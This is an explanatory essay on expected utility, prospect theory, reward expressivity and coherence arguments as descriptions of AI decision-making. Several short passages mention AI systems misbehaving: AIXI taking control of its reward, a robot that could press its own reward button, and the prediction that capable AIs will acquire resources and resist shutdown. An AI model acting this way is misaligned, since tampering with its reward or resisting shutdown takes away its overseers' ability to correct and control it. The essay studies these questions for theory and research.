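# Expected utility, Epstein–Zin preferences and prospect theory as descriptions of how AI systems decide

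## What does it mean to have a utility function?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that an observer can describe the choices of an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, as favouring higher numbers. Most choices have uncertain results, so economists also need a rule for combining these numbers with probabilities. The standard rule is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected utility. Economists developed these tools to describe people, but researchers now also use them to describe large language models, which are programs trained on text that answer questions and increasingly act for their users. Researchers also apply alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses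 from a reference point, and Epstein–Zin preferences, a model of choice over time.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about how to split the stakes of an unfinished gambling game. Pascal proposed giving each player the expected value of his position, meaning the average of the possible payoffs in money, weighted by their probabilities. People soon found a problem with using expected value as a general guide to choice. One example is a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet most people think the ticket is worth very little.

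In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra coin brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many. He proposed measuring satisfaction by the logarithm of total wealth. For a person who owns nothing else, the endless lottery is then exactly as good as $2 for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes another of Bernoulli's examples, in which a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000 ducats costs 9,000 ducats, and a rich man has reason to buy it but a pauper does not. A buyer with wealth w ends up with either w − 9,000 or w + 11,000. Under log utility, the ticket is worth buying when (w − 9,000)(w + 11,000) is greater than w², which happens when w is above 49,500 ducats.

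### Preferences over lotteries

Bernoulli assumed a utility function and worked out choices from it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead with the agent's preferences and asked under what conditions a utility function fits them.

The objects of choice are lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so the word covers a pension plan or a surgical operation as well as a raffle ticket, provided that the agent knows the probabilities or is content to act as if it did. A sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M when it finds L strictly better, and L ∼ M when it is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. An expected-utility description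 then needs four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. The ranking does not loop back on itself.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 at which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
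4. Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0. Mixing the same chance of the same thing into both options does not change which is better.

Few people dispute transitivity. Completeness is easier to doubt, and how easy depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness holds automatically for economists who equate preference with choice, because an agent that has to choose will always choose something. It isn't guaranteed if a preference is a judgement about which option is better. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that the axiom covers lotteries nobody will ever face, and that a person may be unable to say honestly which of them they prefer.

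Continuity looks too strong when one of the outcomes is terrible. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, discusses a gamble that kills you with some probability and otherwise pays £10. Many people say the gamble is unacceptable however small the probability of death. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which also carries a small risk of death.

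Stefánsson also lists a fifth condition, which other presentations build into the definition of a lottery. Under this condition, only the final probabilities matter, however many steps it takes to reach them. A prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row is the same lottery as a prize of £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. This rules out any agent that likes or dislikes gambling itself.

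### The theorem, and how to build the numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an equivalence. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and M. Results of this type go by the name of representation theorems.

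The usual proof also gives a way to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that some chance will make her indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

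Now take a more complicated lottery, such as an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller can replace Bangkok with the Cardiff lottery she finds equally good, which gives her a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. She should therefore prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern chose the utility numbers so that averaging them would be legitimate.

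The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok comes out at 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. Any change of the form au + b with a positive (a positive affine change) leaves every choice where it was, because it turns each expected utility EU into a·EU + b and so cannot reorder them. Other changes can, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%:

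| Utilities of (wet; dry with umbrella; dry without it) | Take the umbrella | Leave it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0; 5; 10 | 5 | 4 | take |
| 1; 21; 41 (four times the first row, plus one) | 21 | 17 | take |
| 2; 4; 8 (same order, different gaps) | 4 | 4.4 | leave |

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on every permissible scale. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 10 is neither high nor low by itself, and comparing two agents' utilities doesn't show who cares more. Two travellers with identical preferences might both prefer Cardiff, one because they would love to go there and the other because they dislike it least.

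The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the agent's choices, but the agent need not compute that function, consult it or know it exists. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay from the AI literature, gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He approves every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every measure above $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, even if he regards any such price as taboo and has never thought of one.

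Even when u is as precise as the theorem allows, it need not match the calculation that produces the choices. Bernoulli's ticket buyer, for example, could multiply w − 9,000 by w + 11,000 and compare the product with w². He would make the same choices as someone who maximises expected log wealth, without taking a logarithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that another formula may fit an agent's psychology better, but ultimately take the expected-utility reading to be the best explanation. Buchak describes a lasting split among philosophers between psychological realists, who hold that utility corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire, and formalists, who regard it as only a convenient summary of preferences.

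### Certainty equivalents and risk aversion

An agent that maximises expected utility can still be cautious with money, and the shape of u determines how cautious. A lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $50. If u(x) = √x, its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, since √25 = 5. This makes $25 the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the lottery. An agent is risk-averse when its certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral when they are equal and risk-seeking when it is above. With u(x) = x the certainty equivalent would be $50, and with u(x) = x² about $71.

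A utility curve that flattens as amounts grow (a concave one) gives risk aversion, and one that steepens gives risk-seeking. A single curve can flatten over some ranges and steepen over others. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a curve to explain why people who insure their houses also visit casinos.

For empirical work economists often want a single number for risk aversion, and the usual choice is the family with constant relative risk aversion:

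u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

The parameter γ equals −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how fast the curve bends relative to the amount at stake. Risk neutrality corresponds to a γ of 0, the square root to 0.5, and Bernoulli's logarithm to 1. The certainty equivalents for an even chance of $50 or $150, which has an expected value of $100, are as follows.

| γ | u(x) | Certainty equivalent |
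|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | $100.00 |
| 0.5 | 2√x | $93.30 |
| 1 | ln x | $86.60 |
| 2 | −1/x | $75.00 |
| 5 | −1/(4x⁴) | $59.28 |

"Constant relative" means that scale drops out. If both prizes are ten times as large, so is every certainty equivalent in the table.

One objection to this treatment of risk matters for anyone who fits such curves to data. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that curvature cannot plausibly explain caution about small sums. Suppose an agent turns down an even bet to lose $10 or gain $11 because its utility curve bends. Then a dollar at the top of the $21 range between those outcomes is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. If the agent would turn the bet down at any level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls by at least this ratio with each further $21, and after $2,100 a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Stefánsson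 reports that, by Rabin's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser who always refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 must also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all.

The other complaint is that the utility function u doesn't separate how much someone values money from how they feel about risk. Two people may both insist that every pound is worth the same to them, yet one accepts an even bet of £100 and the other refuses, because one enjoys risk and the other hates it. Expected utility represents attitudes to risk only through the curvature of u, so the theorist must record the refusal as diminishing value of money. Many economists accept this because they only need u to reproduce people's choices, but it is unsatisfactory for anyone who wants u to explain those choices.

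### When the probabilities also come from choices

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting the probabilities come with the lottery, as at a roulette table. Outside casinos they mostly don't. In 1954 Savage published a version of the theory for such cases. He replaced lotteries with acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. In his own example a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing if it is good. Breaking it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. If preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a utility function u and a probability function P such that the agent ranks every act f by

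U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)),

with the sum running over the states s. Both functions come out of the preferences. P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine change, as before.

Choices alone can reveal a belief, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey explained in 1926. Suppose someone can bet on heads or tails for the same prize, and doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she treats heads and tails as equally likely. If she would rather bet on heads, she gives heads the higher probability. With a rich enough set of bets, one can work out the probabilities she assigns.

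Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that people readily violate this principle. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires P(red) to be greater than P(black), while the second requires the reverse, because yellow is on both sides and cancels. No probability function fits both preferences, so these people are not maximizing subjective expected utility in Savage's sense, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

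### The Allais choices

Known probabilities do not save the theory from trouble of this kind. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In its usual form it asks for two separate decisions:

| Decision | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
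| Two | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

A common pattern is to take the sure million in decision one and the 10% chance of $5 million in decision two. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no utility function allows both. To see this, set u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, and call the utility of $5 million v. The sure million is better than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million when 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. The 10% chance of $5 million is better than an 11% chance of $1 million when 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. No single value of v meets both conditions, however sharply the utility function curves.

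The violated axiom is independence. In decision one, both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing in both options gives decision two. Independence implies that this replacement should not change which option a person prefers. For many people it does, because it removes the certainty of becoming a millionaire and the thought of having thrown that certainty away.

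Savage himself gave the pair of answers his theory forbids, then concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his mind to agree with the theory. Others prefer to redescribe the outcomes. They argue that getting nothing after passing up a sure million is worse than merely getting nothing, so the two zeros in the table are different outcomes and should have different utilities. The answers then no longer violate independence. But Buchak warns that if theorists may split outcomes as finely as they like, no choice could ever count against expected utility, and we would learn almost nothing about what an agent wants by fitting the theory to its choices. A third group, including Buchak, holds that the Allais answers are rational as they stand and that the theory is too narrow.

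Whether or not it is rational, many people do choose this way, and a model of their behaviour has to allow for it. Prospect theory and the family of rank-dependent rules generalise expected utility to do this. Under rank-dependent rules, the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best. Both generalisations fit the Allais pattern but need extra parameters. Some economists still use expected utility to describe people, arguing that no single rival beats it across all experimental settings.

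### Advice, description and design

People use the expected utility formula for at least three purposes, and evidence that matters for one may be irrelevant to another. In its normative use, expected utility is a standard for how an agent ought to choose. Under that standard, someone who gives the Allais answers has a reason to reconsider, even if millions of other people give the same answers. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is still that expected utility is a sound normative standard, even where it fails to describe how people actually choose.

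Used descriptively, the formula is a hypothesis about behaviour, and the Allais answers are evidence against it. Most experiments on AI systems use the formula this way. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the four axioms before fitting any utility curve. The order matters because an agent without a stable ranking has no utility function to estimate. Models that answered without first writing out their reasoning often failed the tests, and the researchers fitted curves only for a model that did reason first.

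Buchak distinguishes this from an interpretive use, in which the theorist assumes that an agent is roughly rational and infers its beliefs and desires from its choices. The theorist can then treat a few choices that don't fit as mistakes, without revising the desires attributed to the agent, whereas someone predicting behaviour would include any regular mistake in the model.

Engineers can write a utility function into a program and have it calculate the expected utility of each available action and take the action with the highest. The usual caution that an agent may only behave as if it had a utility function does not apply to such a program, because its utilities are stored in memory, where anyone with access can read them. If the program assigns x dollars a utility of √x and uses correct probabilities, it may accept $26 for a lottery ticket with an expected value of $50. An owner who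 finds that too cautious can change the program's attitude to risk by raising the exponent.

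## In what sense can an AI system have a utility function?

Saying that an AI system has a utility function may mean that someone wrote one into its program, that a reward shaped the system in training, or that an observer fitted a function to its behaviour afterwards. A system can satisfy any one of these descriptions without the others. Large language models do not store a table of utilities that an engineer can read and edit, so people who talk about their utility functions may mean the training reward or the fitted function.

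A simple chess program has a utility function written into its code and needs no training. It counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, looks a few moves ahead, and picks the move with the best estimated result. Its play need not match this function. A program that looks only two moves ahead may take a pawn and lose its queen on the third move, and someone who inferred its goals from such moves would conclude that it valued taking pawns more than winning.

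The policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. DeepMind trained a version of it with a reward for winning, but the network consists only of weights (learned numbers), none of which records the value of a win. The training reward also doesn't have to match the network's behaviour. A Go network trained with a reward for winning still plays almost at random after its first ten training games.

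A thermostat has no stored utility function and no training, but an observer can still describe it quite well as preferring the room at the temperature set on the dial.

### What a reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the discounted return,

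Σ βᵗrₜ = r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at time t and the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With β = 0.9, three rewards of 10 in a row give a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

A system that maximises expected return is risk-neutral in total reward. A policy with a 50% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise nothing scores 50, the same as a policy that returns 50 for certain. The system can still be risk-averse in dollars if its designer sets the reward for a payment of x dollars to √x.

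Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximising expected total reward is enough to capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. Whether it holds depends partly on which kinds of reward are allowed. Standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

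*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot passes through a left room and then a right room, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room, so the good policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1", and the bad ones are "1 then 1" and "2 then 2". A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to each button in each room. Between them, the good policies use each button once in each room, and so do the bad policies, so the two pairs have the same total return. The good policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones.

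The same problem arises if a designer wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction but doesn't care which. Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

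In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked exactly which preferences over histories (complete sequences of observations and actions) a reward can express. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function over histories. The reward at each step can then be the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require a memory of everything that has happened.

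For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference (γ is the paper's symbol for the discount factor β). Take two histories and put the same step in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the gap between their utilities by a number between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step but cannot reverse the order. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

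u(step, then h) = r(step) + β(step)·u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and the empty history has a utility of 0. The two-button task breaks the fifth axiom. Button 2 in the right room is better if the robot pressed button 1 in the left, and worse if it pressed button 2, so the earlier step reverses the order. The task becomes expressible if the state in the right room records which button the robot pressed before.

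Caution about total reward can also violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is exactly 1. A designer who scores policies by the mean minus three times the variance prefers the second policy, which scores 1 against 0.75 for the first. The best action then depends on the earlier draw, so no Markov reward expresses this goal unless the state includes that draw.

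A better memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a company wants the highest expected profit with an expected safety margin of at least zero. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a margin of 0, and plan B has a profit of 2 and a margin of −1, so the company must choose A. Now suppose a fair coin decides between the chosen plan and a third plan with a profit of 0 and a margin of 1. Mixing the third plan with A gives an expected profit of 0.5, while mixing it with B gives an expected profit of 1 and an expected margin of 0, which is allowed. The company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with hard limits on an average can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

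Their result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis outright, since someone who rejects one of the axioms can also reject the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who relies on reward rules out goals that involve incomparable values. If the designer thinks neither of two outcomes is better, but also that they are not equally good, no pair of numbers can express this.

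### Why a trained system need not pursue its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a policy that earns a lot of reward in training doesn't necessarily pursue reward, even if the reward expresses the designer's task perfectly. In the methods he discusses, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights, so that the actions that led to it become more likely in similar situations. This works whether or not the policy represents the reward in any way.

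Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that produced this behaviour, such as those for recognising trash and picking it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away, so a robot that cares about putting trash away has no reason to do it.

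Training also cannot distinguish seeking reward from seeking something that always accompanies it. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours systems that reach red objects as strongly as systems that seek reward. The trained system may be pursuing reward, red objects or the goal itself. In Turner's test, which separates reward from the task, a reward optimiser would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward.

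One objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these proofs require far more exploration than a real system can do, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument gives good reason not to assume that a trained system pursues its reward, but it is much weaker evidence that the system doesn't. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would take control of its reward. The post contains no experiments, and in 2023 he added a note that it is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan.

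*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes a success metric from a target state. A reward is a success metric, which the training algorithm uses to score behaviour. A target state is something the system itself tries to bring about. If training stops before the system goes into use, the scoring stops too, and only the system's own targets can guide what it does.

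### Reward models and the developer's utility

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, takes its reward from a second network. Human raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

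If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, raters should prefer y₁ 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to give responses with high expected scores, while keeping it close to the original model.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show when scores like these amount to a utility function. They borrow Savage's framework of states, outcomes and acts. Prompts are the states, responses are the outcomes, and a whole language model is an act, except that it gives a lottery over responses for each prompt. A developer's preferences over language models satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function r such that the developer ranks each model π by

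Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x)·r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x.

This utility has to depend on the prompt, because "yes" is a good answer to "Is 7 prime?" and a bad answer to "Is 8 prime?". Savage could separate beliefs from desires because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, a large difference in utility between two responses to a prompt may mean that the developer expects many users to send the prompt, or that a wrong answer would do a lot of harm, and we can't tell which from the developer's preferences.

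Adding the same number to every score for one prompt does not change which model ranks highest, since every model answers that prompt. But the gaps between scores must be comparable across prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that simple comparisons cannot guarantee this. Suppose one model gives safer medical advice and another has a better writing style. Two developers can agree about which response to each prompt is better and still disagree about which model is better overall. Their comparisons would be identical, so no training method that uses only comparisons could give each developer the model they prefer.

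The Bradley–Terry model is meant to solve this by inferring the size of each gap from how often raters agree. But nearly every rater will prefer the corrected answer whether the correction removes a typo or a dangerous medical error, so the two improvements look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement. In a small test in which two models differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts favoured the model that the rater preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons.

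The preferences in this theorem are the developer's. Even a perfect reward model would describe what the developer wants from a chatbot, and according to Turner's argument, the chatbot might end up with other aims.

### Any behaviour maximises something

To find out what goals a trained system has, one can check whether a utility function fits its behaviour. Without further conditions, some utility function always fits. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to argue that a system can maximise expected utility without having goals in the ordinary sense.

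Grace (2021), who disagrees with part of his conclusion, describes the case of a creature that does nothing but twitch. If a history has a utility of 1 when the creature does at every point what it would in fact do there, and 0 otherwise, the creature is certain to get the highest possible utility, so its twitching maximises expected utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a version with rewards, in which a system earns +1 whenever its action matches a chosen policy and −1 when it doesn't. A constant utility function fits a system that acts at random, because it makes every action equally good.

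The construction even covers behaviour that looks irrational. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that pays a little to swap an apple for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear for an apple. It ends up with the fruit it started with and less money (a money pump). No utility function over fruit and money fits these choices if it values money, but a function over whole histories can fit them if it gives the highest utility to histories in which the agent pays to trade in this cycle.

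The best reply is to specify in advance what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only the fruit and money that the agent ends up with, no utility function that values money fits the circular trader, so the claim that an agent has such a function can be false. The theorem doesn't supply this restriction, so the observer has to justify it.

The function should also be simpler than the behaviour it describes. If the creature makes 25 twitches, each in one of four directions, there are 4²⁵ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁵. The utility function singles out one of them, so writing it down takes as much information as writing down the twitches. It doesn't help with prediction either, because the observer must already know the 26th twitch to extend the function to it.

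Suppose an agent is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility is a power of the amount, only the square root fits. The agent should then value an even chance of $400 or nothing at $100. If it would take $60 instead of that gamble, the square root does not describe its choices.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats describing a system in terms of goals as a strategy for predicting what it will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we predict it by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is useless for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do.

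*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of a thermostat and of AlphaGo's policy network. For the thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network, the mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while the goal-based description, "it wants to win at Go", takes a few words.

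Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which allows 4²⁴ different rules. If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

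P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each likelihood on the right is an average over all the rules, or over all the goals and rates of mistakes. Their likelihoods imply roughly these odds:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
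| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green (goal may change) | agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path (goal must stay fixed) | device | 1 trillion to 1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to reach a balloon in such an awkward place at all. But the verdicts depend on the observer's list of goals. If the list had included "run in circles", the first triangle might have counted as an agent.

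A more general version of the method deals with this by penalising complicated goals. It allows any utility function that a computer can calculate, but gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the function's shortest description. Specifying one of four balloons as the goal takes 2 bits, while a function that lists 25 twitches, each in one of four directions, takes 50. A device that lists the same twitches also needs about 50 bits, so describing the creature as an agent is no shorter.

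One difficulty is that a device may be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computing time.

The last two rows of the table are for the same path. The triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to a second goal, so its route is very inefficient for any single goal. An observer who allows only one fixed utility function would wrongly conclude that the triangle has no goal.

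## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable AI will behave as an expected-utility maximiser whatever its designers intended, because any other way of choosing wastes things that the AI values. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It relies on the notion of a dominated strategy, which leaves the agent worse off than some other available strategy in a respect it cares about, and better off in none. The coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

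1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility description is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit an expected-utility description.

People who accept the conclusion often go on to predict that such systems will acquire resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

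### Pumping money out of a cycle

Yudkowsky's first example is a money pump like the earlier one with fruit, but with pizza. Suppose an agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay at least a cent for a slice it likes better. It starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar, and pays a cent each time to swap to pineapple, then to onion, then back to mushroom, which leaves it with 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has one cent left. (In Yudkowsky's version only the first swap costs anything, which is already enough to make the strategy dominated.)

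This pump works on an agent that considers each offer only as it arrives. An agent that knows it will get these three offers, each open only if it accepted the one before, can foresee that if it held the onion slice, it would pay to go back to mushroom. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with mushroom, which it likes less than pineapple. So it stops after the first trade, having paid one cent for a slice it prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the four axioms with more elaborate arguments that target agents who know every offer in advance.

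### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with the four axioms, but neither it nor Savage's theorem is about trades or losses.

Two other results concern losses, but neither shows that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This result restricts only beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs obey those rules can still have preferences that violate the axioms. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer. Under it, no other policy dominates a given policy for acting on observations if and only if the given policy maximises expected utility for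 some assignment of probabilities that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Several readers complained that Thornley was quibbling about the word "theorem", and one of them offered the missing argument. The pizza pump would establish transitivity. A trader could swap two goods that the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction suited him, since the agent would have no reason to object. Wald's theorem would then complete the argument. The dispute therefore depends on whether a trader can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

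### An agent that cannot compare two things

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Or the agent may have a preferential gap, which a small improvement need not close. In Thornley's example, a person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with a dollar. The person will pick one if they have to, but the pick may be arbitrary, so it doesn't show indifference. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) treats such gaps as ubiquitous in ordinary life.

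Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A+. Someone offers it B in exchange, and since it does not prefer A+ to B, it may accept. Then someone offers it A for B, and it may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

The agent could have avoided this loss by declining either trade, without acting against a preference. To rule out such losses, Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent may not take A after giving up A+, so it keeps the album.

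He also proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must choose Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X by transitivity, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, and would have taken X.

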